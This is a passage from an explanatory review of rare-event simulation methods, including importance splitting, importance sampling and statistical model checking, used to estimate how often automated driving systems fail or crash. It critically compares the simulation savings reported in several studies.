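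Such a count ignores timing. Dengler and colleagues give the example of a system with a backup battery, which goes down only if the mains supply fails while the battery is out for replacement. The battery needs replacing 9.8 to 12 time units after its last replacement, each replacement takes at most 0.1 units, and the mains fails after 18 to 20 units. At the start, a plain count puts the failure two events away, with the battery going out and then the mains failing. But the first replacement ends by 12.1 at the latest, before the mains can fail. The shortest possible route to failure has four events, in which the battery goes out, comes back and goes out again just before the mains fails at nearly 20.

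Their method searches backwards too, but for each state it also works out which remaining times on the timers can lead to the failure. It then scores each simulated run by its state and timers together. For example, if the first battery replacement is due at 9.9 and the mains failure at 19.9, the run is four events from failure, but if the mains failure is due at 18.4 instead, it is 14 events away.

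The developers tested the method on a model they had designed to suit it, in which four components have to fail in a particular order, with a failure probability of about 5.2 × 10⁻⁷. After 30 minutes, the 95% margin was ±3.6 × 10⁻⁷ for plain Monte Carlo, ±7.0 × 10⁻⁷ for splitting without timing, and ±1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the best version with timing. Splitting with a poor score was therefore worse than no splitting. The plain Monte Carlo margin is misleadingly small because it comes from a single failure, when about three were expected. With the expected number it would have been about ±6.1 × 10⁻⁷, so plain Monte Carlo would need roughly 19 times as long to match the best version.

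*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026), a follow-up the next year, made two improvements. The simulator now redraws the timers after each restart, given how long they have already been running, so copies of a run no longer share the same future. It also abandons a run as soon as the remaining time is too short for a failure. The table gives results for the same four-component model after 20 minutes, all with the same splitting algorithm. The last column shows how long plain Monte Carlo would take to reach the same margin.

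| Method | 95% margin | Plain Monte Carlo time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | ±1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 minutes |
| Splitting, timing ignored | ±1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 minutes |
| Splitting, timing included | ±2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 hours |
| The same, with redrawn timers | ±6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 days |
| The same, with hopeless runs abandoned | ±4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 16 days |
| The same, with both | ±3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 28 days |

The same study also tested a larger model with a failure probability of a few in a hundred million. Plain Monte Carlo produced no failures in 17 million runs. Two versions of splitting estimated the probability at (2.6 ± 0.1) × 10⁻⁸ and (3.2 ± 0.14) × 10⁻⁸. Both versions are unbiased in theory, but their estimates differ by far more than these margins allow, so at least one margin is too narrow. Bréhier and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement.

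None of these models involves driving, though many crashes depend on timing, as when a light changes just as a pedestrian steps out. The backward search needs a formal model that lists every event and timer. Engineers can write one for traffic lights and scripted pedestrians, but not for a neural network that drives the car.

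## What have Plasma Lab and other statistical model checkers shown about driving systems?

Researchers have applied several statistical model checkers to driving systems, and most of their published results concern common events, such as a car stopping in the middle of a junction. Plasma Lab, developed at the French institute Inria in Rennes, can also measure much rarer events because it includes importance sampling and importance splitting. However, its published rare-event results come from models unrelated to driving.

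### How Plasma Lab works

Plasma Lab keeps the simulator, the property checker and the statistical algorithm separate, as plug-ins around a small controller. According to the PLASMA Lab manual, the algorithm calls the checker, which calls the simulator. Engineers can replace one part without rewriting the others, for example to use their own driving simulator. Legay and colleagues consider this plug-in design the main difference between Plasma Lab and other tools.

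Plasma Lab's simulator plug-ins cover the modelling language of the exact checker PRISM, chemical reactions, compiled programs, SystemC (a C++ library for modelling hardware and embedded software) and Simulink, which car makers use to design control software. Simulink support began as a proof of concept in version 1.2.6. The 2016 overview *Plasma Lab* explains that engineers can work in a graphical interface, call the tool from the command line or build it into another program.

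The PLASMA Lab plug-in page lists nine algorithms, including plain Monte Carlo, Wald's sequential test, importance splitting and the cross-entropy method. For plain Monte Carlo, the user enters either a number of runs or a margin and a risk. If the user enters a margin and a risk, the tool uses the Chernoff bound, so for rare failures an engineer would do better to enter a number of runs and calculate an exact interval from the result.

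Importance splitting needs a score for each partial run, and the score often depends on how far the run has progressed towards violating the property. Most checkers don't give users access to that information. Plasma Lab lets the user write an observer, a small program that updates variables during the run according to rules of the form "if this condition holds, update that variable". For a rule against standing still for 60 seconds at a green light, an observer could count the seconds since the car last moved and report the highest count so far as the score. The tool can translate many temporal-logic formulas into observers, and the user then only has to edit the score. Observers work with any simulator plug-in.

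For large experiments, the user installs a companion program, Plasma Lab Service, on other computers. For importance splitting, Plasma Lab runs a separate, smaller experiment on each computer and averages the estimates.

### Is it still maintained?

Plasma Lab is probably no longer under active development. Its latest regular release is 1.4.4, and PLASMA Lab's *SMC for incomplete models* announced an experimental version, 1.4.5, for models in which some facts are unknown. The release notes are undated, but the three contacts named on the PLASMA Lab home page all belonged to one Inria security team in 2019. IRISA's *Activity Report 2019*, from the Rennes computer science institute that shared the team with Inria, lists eight pieces of software for that team, and Plasma Lab isn't one of them. The team still used Plasma Lab's importance splitting in a tool for analysing attacks on connected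 devices, for cases where successful attacks were rare. A company that adopted Plasma Lab now would probably have to maintain it itself.

### Rare events in other systems

Legay and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on a model of a system with six types of subsystem, each containing three to seven components. Components fail at random, and repairs happen 200 to 1,500 times as fast as failures. They estimated the probability that all the components of one type are broken at once before the system returns to its fault-free starting state.

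The algorithm used 10,000 runs per round. The average estimate, excluding the first two rounds, was 1.7% below the exact value, which PRISM could calculate for this model. The variance was more than 100,000 times smaller than that of plain Monte Carlo, so 10,000 runs gave about the same precision as a billion plain ones. The algorithm adjusted only 12 numbers, a failure rate and a repair rate for each type of subsystem. A driving simulation can have thousands of random inputs, which makes a good proposal much harder to find.

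In a second test, Legay and colleagues simulated a chemical reaction that starts with 1,000 molecules of each of two substances. They estimated the probability that an intermediate product reaches an unusually high level, such as 995 molecules. With 1,000 runs per round, they obtained extremely small probabilities, on a scale that extends down to 10⁻²⁸. The model was too large for an exact calculation, so they checked the estimates against separate simulation experiments.

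They tested importance splitting on two standard problems from computer science, both with probabilities near one in a million:

- **Leader election.** Twenty computers make random choices until one of them becomes the leader. The rare event is that they still have no leader after 420 steps, and the score is based on how long a run has lasted without one. The model has about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ states.
- **Dining philosophers.** In a group of 150 philosophers who share forks, the rare event is that one particular philosopher eats within 30 steps. The score combines the stages on the way to eating with a preference for runs that reach them quickly. The model has about 2.3 × 10¹⁴⁴ states.

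Neither problem had an exact answer available, so Legay and colleagues used the average of 200 precise estimates as a reference. They then repeated each experiment 100 times to compare the spread of the adaptive algorithm, the fixed-level algorithm and the average of five fixed-level experiments running in parallel. They don't say how many runs the estimates took, so these tests don't show how many fewer runs the algorithms need than plain Monte Carlo. Both problems also have convenient scores, since leader election fails simply by taking too long, whereas a collision seldom has such a simple measure of progress.

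### A car at a crossroads

Quilbeuf and colleagues, from Inria, the car maker Renault and other French institutions, tested an automated car's perception and decision-making systems separately. They focused on road junctions, where more than 8% of European road deaths occur, and left connecting the two systems for later work.

The perception system, CMCDOT, divides the car's surroundings into small cells and estimates whether each one is empty, contains something fixed or moving, or is unknown. The Gazebo simulator provided the crossroads, vehicles and laser sensors, and the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software framework, ran the same perception code as the real car. The researchers wrote a formula that compares the system's collision warnings with the simulated truth, but they published no probabilities for it. They found it hard to score such a map of cells because each candidate measure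 captured only one aspect of its quality. One solution they considered was to judge the perception system by its effect on automatic braking.

The decision-making system chooses the car's acceleration. It estimates what the other driver intends to do and what the traffic rules expect that driver to do, and treats a difference between the two as a sign of danger. For this part the researchers used SCANeR, a simulator from the car industry. They turned their performance indicators into formulas in bounded linear temporal logic, where t is the time needed to cross the junction and b is an adjustable limit:

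| Indicator | Formula |
|---|---|
| Acceleration never exceeds the limit | G[0,t] (acceleration ≤ b) |
| Acceleration never exceeds the limit for more than a second | G[0,t] F[0,1] (acceleration ≤ b) |
| The number of stops stays within the limit | G[0,t] (stops ≤ b) |
| The car crosses within d seconds | F[0,d] crossed |

The researchers calculated the probability for a range of limits, rather than choosing one in advance, and plotted the results as curves. The car's acceleration or braking exceeded 0.8 metres per second squared in every run but never exceeded 2, which they consider comfortable for passengers.

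Quilbeuf and colleagues also counted stops in the critical area, where a stationary car blocks all the roads. The car avoided stopping there with probability 0.9. In the other 10% of runs, they couldn't tell from the formula whether the car had stopped to avoid a collision or because of a software fault. They suggest using more detailed indicators to distinguish the two. Hard emergency braking is an unlikely explanation, since it would far exceed 2 metres per second squared.

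Quilbeuf and colleagues don't report how many runs they did. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 runs would be enough to estimate any of these probabilities to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. For each run, they extracted times, stops, acceleration and whether the car had crossed, but not collisions, so the study doesn't estimate how often the car would crash.

Two publications from 2019 continued this work. *Validation of Perception and Decision-Making Systems for Autonomous Driving* applies the same method to both systems, with more extensive results for decision-making. *Statistical Model Checking based Validation* (Barbier, Quilbeuf and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure for other engineers. An expert on the system defines the indicators, a validation engineer writes them as formulas, and a simulation engineer produces the traces. By then the group was using the CARLA simulator with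 ROS, and randomly chose the starting positions and speeds of both vehicles and whether the other vehicle was a car or a motorcycle. Barbier and colleagues warn that experts must set the limits in the formulas. For example, statistical model checking can estimate how often a car takes more than ten seconds to cross, but not whether ten seconds is too long.

### Has anyone used Plasma Lab to measure rare crashes?

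No published driving study appears to use Plasma Lab's importance sampling or importance splitting. Quilbeuf and colleagues refer only to "our statistical model checker", which was probably Plasma Lab, since Axel Legay, one of its developers, took part in the study. They did not need rare-event methods, because plain Monte Carlo can estimate a probability of 0.1 with a relative error of 10% in 900 runs.

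Plasma Lab's importance sampling is also hard to apply to driving simulators. It works on models in PRISM's language, where every event has an explicit rate that the tool can raise or lower. A car in CARLA or SCANeR has no such list of rates, so engineers would have to write the altered simulation and its likelihood ratios themselves. Importance splitting fits better because observers work with any simulator, but it still needs one that can restart a run from a saved state.

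### A controller in a traffic jam

*Statistical Model-Checking for Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation*, by Barbot, Bérard, Duplouy and Haddad, used COSMOS, a different tool from the one in the Inria work it is sometimes grouped with. Ballarini and Barbot (2021), in *Cosmos*, explain that the tool represents a property as an automaton, a small machine that changes state as the simulation runs. The automaton can also keep running totals, such as the distance driven, so COSMOS can estimate averages as well as probabilities.

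Barbot and colleagues used this to study the probability of a collision and the expected distance travelled, so their work is more directly about safety than the crossroads study. Their C++ controller reads the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and adjusts the car's own. The model of the other drivers produces positions and speeds directly, which helps keep runs fast because there is no need to render images or simulate lidar. COSMOS offers sequential tests and most of the usual confidence intervals, and the researchers say its efficiency allowed them to run several experiments.

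### A platoon on ice

*Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon* (Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2026) studies a line of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. It uses the statistical mode of Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks and deadlines. Unlike the crossroads study, it models the whole system, including the vehicles' physics, in Uppaal's own language.

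The platoon has a leader and three followers. Each follower aims for the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, plus a correction for the difference in speed. It also aims for that vehicle's speed, raised if the gap is larger than desired and lowered if it is smaller. From these targets the controller calculates an engine torque, and a tyre model calculates how much of it the road surface can transmit. Only the timing of the leader's commands is random. The leader accelerates for 30 to 40 seconds, holds its speed for 20 to 30, slows down for 10 to 20, and starts again. After 60 seconds the first follower leaves, and the vehicles behind it close the gap.

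Bernardeschi and colleagues tested four road surfaces, three desired distances and four torque limits. Each run covered 300 seconds of driving, and a collision meant that two of the four-metre-long vehicles overlapped. On dry asphalt, all 138 runs were free of collisions, and the tool reported with 97% confidence that the probability of no collision is at least 0.97. If the true probability were exactly 0.97, 138 runs in a row would be collision-free only 1.5% of the time.

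This is weak evidence of safety, because a platoon that collided in 1% of its five-minute runs would have a 25% chance of completing 138 runs without a collision. Showing with the same confidence that collisions occur in fewer than one run in 10,000 would take about 42,000 collision-free runs.

On snow, the lower limit of the tool's interval fell to 0.96 with a torque limit of 300 newton-metres and to 0.94 with 900. The results were far worse on ice, and the table gives them for a desired distance of 15 metres and a torque limit of 300 newton-metres.

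| Vehicles checked | Runs without a collision | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Follower 1 and the leader | 138 of 138 | 100% |
| Follower 2 and the vehicle ahead | 239 of 244 | 98% |
| Follower 3 and the vehicle ahead | 450 of 1,264 | 36% |
| All pairs | 459 of 1,271 | 36% |

Nearly all the collisions therefore involve the last vehicle. In the example run that the researchers describe, a follower left, the two vehicles behind it sped up to catch the leader, and the first of them then slowed down. The last one was too close to avoid it. This is a useful result for a designer, who now knows which situation to fix, and a separate formula for each pair was enough to find it. (The published interval for all pairs, 0.30 to 0.36, is slightly too low for these counts. The exact 97% interval is about 0.33 to 0.39.)

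The number of runs differs from row to row because the tool apparently continues until both ends of its interval are within 0.03 of the estimate. Stopping as soon as an interval is narrow enough can make it contain the true value less often than its stated confidence implies, as Kueffner and colleagues showed for similar procedures. This hardly affects a finding as clear as 36%, but it would matter more for a result close to a pass mark.

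On ice, the researchers found the platoon free of collisions only with a desired distance of 10 metres and a torque limit of 100 newton-metres. But that limit leaves the vehicles too weak to stay together. Even on dry asphalt with a desired distance of 20 metres, the first follower's largest gap averaged 4.3 times that distance. An engineer who checked only for collisions could therefore choose a setting that prevents them only by letting the platoon break up.

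With a desired distance of 15 metres, the average gaps in the Uppaal model differ from those in an earlier Simulink model by at most half a metre. But both models are simplified and come from overlapping groups of researchers, and the comparison involved no road test. The Uppaal model also assumes that vehicles move along a straight line and exchange messages instantly and without errors, so it can't show collisions caused by lost radio messages.

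In their review of earlier work, Bernardeschi and colleagues also mention a 2020 study by Paigwar and others, several of them from the crossroads project. It too used statistical model checking to measure performance indicators, in this case for a collision-avoidance system.

### Reusing runs for different routes

Pomalapally and colleagues combine simulation runs from four short pieces of road (a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve) so that they don't have to simulate every route from scratch. They built a prototype of the method into VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems.

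To combine the pieces, the method converts the property into a monitor, a small state machine that stores only the information needed to check that property. For the rule against driving slowly for more than three consecutive time steps, the monitor counts consecutive slow steps and switches permanently to "violated" at the fourth. The procedure for a straight road followed by an intersection is as follows.

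1. Simulate each piece separately and store the traces.
2. Run the monitor on the traces from the straight road, and record the share that end in each monitor state, such as "two slow steps so far".
3. Run the monitor on the traces from the intersection, once from each of those states.
4. Give each intersection trace a weight, because cars that have just driven along the straight road may arrive at different speeds from those in the stored traces.
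5. Add up the weighted results. The share that never reaches "violated" is the estimate for the whole route.

The weight in step 4 is a likelihood ratio, as in importance sampling. It equals the probability density of the trace's first state among cars leaving the straight road, divided by its density among cars starting at the intersection. The exact densities are unknown, so the method estimates them by placing a small bell curve on each observed state and adding the curves.

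If a route's pieces are chosen at random or come in random order, the method averages the results over the possible choices or orders.

Pomalapally and colleagues tested seven routes, five with a fixed order and two with random choices or a random order. They checked four properties on each route, for 28 combinations. Besides the slow-driving rule, one property forbids more than one near-stop, one requires the car to go fast, then slow, then fast again, and one requires sharp steering for three consecutive steps. They simulated each piece 1,000 times for the combined estimates and each complete route 1,000 times for comparison.

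The two estimates usually agreed fairly well, differing by 0.039 on average and by no more than about 0.08 in 27 of the 28 combinations. Two independent 1,000-run estimates of the same probability would differ by less than 0.02 on average, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap. The combining step probably adds some error.

The largest difference, 0.116, was for the steering property on a route with a straight road followed by the other three pieces in random order, where direct simulation gave 0.310 and the combined method gave 0.426. The weights can correct for mismatched starting states only if the stored traces include states like those that occur on the route. If cars leave a curve at an angle that no stored intersection trace starts from, weighting cannot correct the estimate. The researchers reduce this problem by varying the road geometry and the cars' starting speeds and headings.

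They also compared the two methods under a time limit. Direct simulation had 15 minutes for each route, and the combined method had 15 minutes for each piece, with the pieces running in parallel. The combined method produced 14.6 times as many traces on average, because short pieces take less time to simulate. The table shows how far each method's estimates were, on average, from its own estimates with 1,000 traces.

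| Time limit | Combinations | Direct simulation | Combined pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | All 28 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 15 minutes | 8 with random choice or order | 0.089 | 0.059 |
| 60 minutes | 8 with random choice or order | 0.063 | 0.029 |
| Same total simulation time | All 28 | 0.039 | 0.038 |

In the last row, the four pieces shared 15 minutes in total, and the advantage disappeared. The time saved therefore comes from reusing the pieces. Simulating the five fixed routes directly took 75 minutes, while one 15-minute set of pieces could serve all five with about the same accuracy. Each additional route made of the same pieces saves more time.

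These comparisons favor the combined method because the table measures each method against its own 1,000-trace estimate, which hides any error that the combining step makes every time. The figures for routes with random choices or a random order are also doubtful. After 60 minutes, direct simulation of one such route gave an estimate of 0.51 for the fast-slow-fast property from 76 traces, compared with 0.325 from 1,000 traces. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments, which suggests that the two sets of runs came from different distributions.

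The method also does little for rare failures. Its weights correct the runs' starting states but don't make violations more frequent, so 1,000 traces per piece will usually contain no example of a one-in-a-million failure. A small absolute error can also be large relative to a small probability. In the least likely case tested, the fast-slow-fast property on a straight road followed by one randomly chosen piece, direct simulation gave 0.013 and the combined method gave 0.042. The difference of less than 0.03 is among the smaller ones in the study, but the combined estimate is more than three times the direct one.

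## How many simulations have rare-event methods saved in driving tests?

In the driving experiments where the savings can be calculated, rare-event methods needed roughly 20 to 200 times fewer simulations than plain Monte Carlo for the same precision, for failures that occur in about 6 out of 100,000 runs. Some researchers have published much larger factors, up to 100,000, and in at least one experiment these methods probably saved no simulations.

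A method's saving here is the number of plain Monte Carlo runs needed for the same relative error, divided by all the runs the method used, including those used to learn where failures occur. Few researchers publish this ratio, so most of the savings below are calculated from their intervals and spreads. The number of plain Monte Carlo runs is N = (1 − p)/(r²p), where p is the failure probability and r is the relative error.

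### A cruise control that gets too close

Henning-Günther, Grujic and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested an adaptive cruise control in the commercial driving simulator SILAB (*Verifying Safety of Safety-Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization*, 2025). The controller tries to stay 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead. In each run, that car brakes from a speed between 24 and 32 metres per second to one between 15 and 20, with both speeds drawn uniformly at random. A run counts as a failure if the gap falls more than 12.75 metres short of the target. This is far from a crash, since at 30 metres per second the target gap is 45 metres and a car at the failure threshold still has about 32 metres of road ahead.

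The method combines a search with importance sampling:

1. For 150 runs, an optimisation algorithm divides the rectangle of possible speeds into boxes. It keeps splitting the boxes in which the car came closest to failure.
2. For the other 850 runs, the method picks a box at random, draws speeds evenly from within it, and weights each failing run by its likelihood ratio.

No box is more than twice as likely to be picked as any other. Sampling is dense near the failures only because the boxes there are so small. Every box can always be picked, so the method can't exclude any part of the rectangle by mistake.

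Henning-Günther and colleagues repeated the experiment 40 times, each time comparing their method with 1,000 plain Monte Carlo runs. Their method found failures in all 40 repetitions, while most of the plain batches found none. In one repetition, which they give as an example, the 95% interval for the failure probability was 2.97 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.81 × 10⁻⁵. Its midpoint, 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, has a relative error of about 27%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 210,000 runs to match that error, about 210 times as many as their method used, including its 150 learning runs. The true probability in this simulator is unknown, so the interval can't be checked independently.

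The problem is also easy. It has only two inputs, and the same inputs always produce the same result because the simulator gives the car exact positions with no sensor noise. A probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a patch of the input rectangle about the size of a square with sides of 0.05 metres per second. That patch probably lies in the corner where the car ahead brakes from the highest speed to the lowest, which an engineer could have guessed.

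The researchers then added two inputs, the time gap at which braking starts and the maximum deceleration, and repeated the comparison 20 times with a stricter definition of failure. The median variance was still much lower than for plain Monte Carlo, but the average variance was higher because one repetition produced a very wide interval. They attribute that interval to uneven weights, a general problem with importance sampling. The extra inputs also make the search coarser, because a hundred equal boxes divide each range into ten parts when there are two inputs but only about three when there are four.

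They tested accuracy on a mathematical function with several peaks, where they knew the failure probabilities from 100 million evaluations. With 10,000 evaluations per estimate, their method had a lower average error than plain Monte Carlo at all three failure thresholds. It reduced the variance by up to a factor of about 100, and the improvement grew as failures became rarer. The search never uses the failure threshold, so engineers can change it and recompute the estimate from the same runs.

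### Two cars that want the same lane

*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies importance splitting to a much rarer event. Two self-driving cars move into the same empty lane at the same moment, one from each side. Each car is modeled as a set of equations with random disturbances and a simple steering controller, so there is no driving software in the usual sense. A car can notice the other when they are close enough. After a random reaction delay, it estimates the time to collision and returns to its own lane if the estimate is 10 seconds or less.

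The levels are six ellipses around each car, and the smallest fits tightly around the bodywork. A run reaches a level when the two cars' ellipses of that size overlap. The researchers simulated 100 runs per level and repeated the procedure 100 times, so each estimate used at most 60,000 partial runs. They varied the size of the elliptical zone in which the cars notice each other.

| Half-length of the awareness zone | Collision probability by splitting | By plain Monte Carlo |
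|---|---|---|
| 5.04 m | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5.19 m | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5.33 m | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 5.42 m | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 5.54 m | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

Half a metre of extra awareness makes a collision about 350 times less likely. Plain Monte Carlo and splitting agree in the first two rows. In the others, plain Monte Carlo gives zeros, which can't confirm any particular small probability. Zaker and colleagues still take the zeros as evidence that splitting is superior, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), a collection of benchmark results for stochastic models, repeats that interpretation.

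The zeros may even be evidence against the splitting estimates. Zaker and colleagues don't state how many plain runs they did, but they report the first two results as 1.8000 × 10⁻⁴ and 7.9000 × 10⁻⁵, which a round number of runs can produce only if it is a multiple of one million. If they also used a million runs in the third row, the splitting estimate predicts between seven and eight collisions and about a one in 2,000 chance of seeing none. Either they used fewer plain runs there, or the splitting estimate is too high.

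They report only the average of the 100 repetitions, not the spread, so the saving can't be calculated directly. In the best case, with equal chances of passing every level, the estimate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ would have a relative error of about 9%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 240 million runs to match that, 4,000 times as many. The true saving is probably smaller, because they spaced the ellipses evenly, with no reason to expect that this would make the chances equal.

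### A complete planner on a simulated test track

The largest recent experiment is in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tested Autoware.Universe, an openly available ADS, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The car drove laps through signalised intersections and roundabouts, among other vehicles with behaviour modelled on human drivers.

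The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), explains how the importance sampling works. At every time step, the simulator considers what each nearby vehicle might do. It multiplies the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, and picks out the vehicle with the highest total. Only that vehicle becomes more likely to do something dangerous, and all the others drive normally. Most time steps are uneventful and have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which limits the weight degeneracy that long runs otherwise cause. (As printed, the formula for the raised probability gives values far above 1, so a term is probably missing.)

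After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. They didn't compare this estimate with a plain Monte Carlo run of the same software, so we can't tell from the experiment how many simulations their method saved.

Autoware.Universe probably did not need a rare-event method, because at the estimated rate it crashes about once every 330 miles. If the route is a mile long, 3,500 ordinary laps would contain about ten crashes, and 33,000 miles would be enough to estimate the crash rate with a relative error of 10%. For software as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take 33 million miles. The method would be far more valuable there, but nobody has yet shown with a complete planner that it works at that level.

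The saving also depends on how well the simulator predicts what is dangerous for the car under test. It estimates the chance of a crash from a model of human driving, but a driving system may fail where a human would not. In one roundabout, Autoware.Universe got stuck after replanning around a vehicle that had slightly encroached on its path, a fault the developers fixed after the researchers reported it. With the human-driver model, however, the researchers needed no runs of the tested software to learn the proposal distribution.

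### A truck planner and a pedestrian crossing

Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 plain simulations of a commercial truck planner without a collision, then used two learning methods on the same scenario. Each method had 1,000 training runs followed by 300 evaluation runs. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of its evaluation runs. The other method, which trains a neural network to generate noise patterns that bring the truck closer and closer to a collision, caused one in nine runs (3.1%). Warner and colleagues judged that in four of those nine runs, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle.

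They did not estimate the failure probability. Adaptive stress testing had the higher failure rate but would have been the worse starting point for an estimate, because it mostly produced extremely unlikely failures. The sensor noise in its runs had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the generated patterns, which were about as probable as ordinary noise. That is a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ in probability density. The comparison is rough because each run's log-probability is summed only up to the collision, but failures that improbable would have weights close to zero in an estimate.

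Delecki and colleagues, by contrast, measured a probability and could check it. In one of their tests, a car that follows the Intelligent Driver Model approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Five random disturbances at each of 100 time steps, or 500 random inputs in total, affect the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's perception of the pedestrian's position and speed. Ten million plain runs gave a collision probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of about 4%.

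Delecki and colleagues gave each method 50,000 runs per trial and did ten trials. The estimates from their state-dependent proposal were off by 9% on average, compared with 22% for the cross-entropy method and 28% for plain Monte Carlo. Plain Monte Carlo was lucky, since 50,000 runs should produce only about three collisions and an average error of 46%. Judging by the spread of the ten estimates, Delecki and colleagues' method reduced the number of simulations needed by a factor of about 20. The 50,000 runs include those used for learning, which also contribute to the final estimate.

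### The work that led here

In 2006, Gietelink and colleagues proposed adaptive importance sampling for validating driver-assistance systems, also using cruise control as the test case. They built the proposal distribution from the results of earlier rounds by placing a small bell curve on each useful sample. The German Aerospace Center's 2025 method is similar but uses boxes instead of bell curves. Zhao and colleagues applied importance sampling to lane changes in 2017 and car-following in 2018.

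O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) moved from single functions to complete driving systems, including neural networks for perception and control. They learned a model of normal highway traffic and used an adaptive form of importance sampling to estimate the probability of an accident. They reported a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over plain Monte Carlo, one of the smallest in the field, although the system they tested was among the most realistic.

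Norden and colleagues (2019) used a similar framework for a black-box assessment of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that comma.ai sells hardware for. Warner and colleagues overlook this test when they write that learning-based importance sampling had so far worked only on simpler, academic planners.

Neural bridge sampling, from Sinha and colleagues (2020), moves simulations towards failure through a series of intermediate distributions, and uses neural networks to shorten each step. Its tests included a simulated car race. Delecki and colleagues place this method and Norden's among those that are generally feasible only with few random inputs, or that need expert knowledge or a differentiable system, where a computer can calculate how a small change in the inputs changes the outcome. They tried to remove those limits with a proposal that depends only on the current state.

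Feng and colleagues (2023) reported the largest speed-up, between 1,000 and 100,000 times. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because almost nothing happens in most of the training data, so they deleted the uneventful moments and trained on the rest, which they call dense reinforcement learning. They also tested a real car on a track among simulated vehicles. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment. Several members of the 2023 team took part in the Autoware.Universe test.

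### Splitting with traffic rules as the score

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, combined adaptive importance splitting with signal temporal logic. They score each partial run by its robustness. Their software stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing the formula from the start at every time step, which speeds up the property checker but doesn't reduce the number of simulations.

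The system under test is a lane-change planner in the CommonRoad simulator. A car on a highway has to get around a stationary obstacle while two other vehicles cut in. CommonRoad doesn't simulate lidar, so the researchers trained a statistical model on 65,500 examples of real lidar data to reproduce the mistakes of a standard lidar detector, such as missing or misplacing a vehicle. They checked four rules based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and used 100,000 plain simulation runs to find the true probabilities.

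Splitting started with 250 runs and replaced the 25 safest in each round. Innes and Ramamoorthy don't report the total number of simulations, but each round multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so the total can be calculated from the probability. The table compares the spread of their estimates with the relative error that plain Monte Carlo would have with the same number of runs, both as percentages of the true probability.

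| Rule | True probability | Average estimate by splitting | Runs used (calculated) | Spread of splitting | Error of plain Monte Carlo with as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 68% | 28% |
| Preserve traffic flow | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 1,600 | 94% | 42% |
| No unnecessary braking | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1,700 | 105% | 54% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,600 | 3,750% | 280% |

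Plain Monte Carlo would have been more precise for every rule, even if the restarted runs took only half as long as full ones. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that their method gives better estimates in fewer simulations, but they compared it with only 250 plain runs, the number that splitting starts with. They acknowledge that the adaptive choice of runs makes sample efficiency hard to compare.

The estimate for the rarest rule is about seven times too high. The "true" value behind it is also shaky, because a probability of 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ means about five violations in 100,000 runs, and the exact 95% interval for five violations extends from 1.6 to 11.7 per 100,000. (The published spread for this rule can't be right as a standard deviation. Five estimates that average 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ and are never negative can't vary by as much as 1.8 × 10⁻³.)

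An ideal version of the algorithm with 250 runs would have an error of about 14% for the safe-distance rule, so something other than the number of runs, possibly the robustness score, limits the actual algorithm's accuracy here. The researchers found that, for the rarest rule, discarding too few or too many runs per round often left all the runs with the same robustness, so the algorithm could not choose which to keep.

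Importance sampling did far worse on this problem, and its estimates made the planner look extremely safe. With ten rounds of 250 runs, the cross-entropy method gave an average estimate of 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the traffic-flow rule, about 800 trillion times too low. It found more failures in each round while its estimate kept falling, because it had learned to produce failures that almost never occur. A fixed proposal that missed half of all obstacles gave 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ for the safe-distance rule, where the true value is nearly one in a hundred.

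### Why nobody can rank these savings

The same method saves more simulations when failures are rarer. In the sensor-noise example, centring the proposal on the failure threshold cut the number of simulations by a factor of 185,000 at a failure probability of one in a million, but it would cut the number by a factor of only 37 at one in 100. A published saving therefore means little without the failure probability.

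Savings can also differ greatly between systems with similar failure probabilities. Delecki and colleagues applied the same method with the same number of runs (50,000) to four systems, including an aircraft that has to avoid another aircraft. Each saving in the table is calculated from the spread of ten estimates, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

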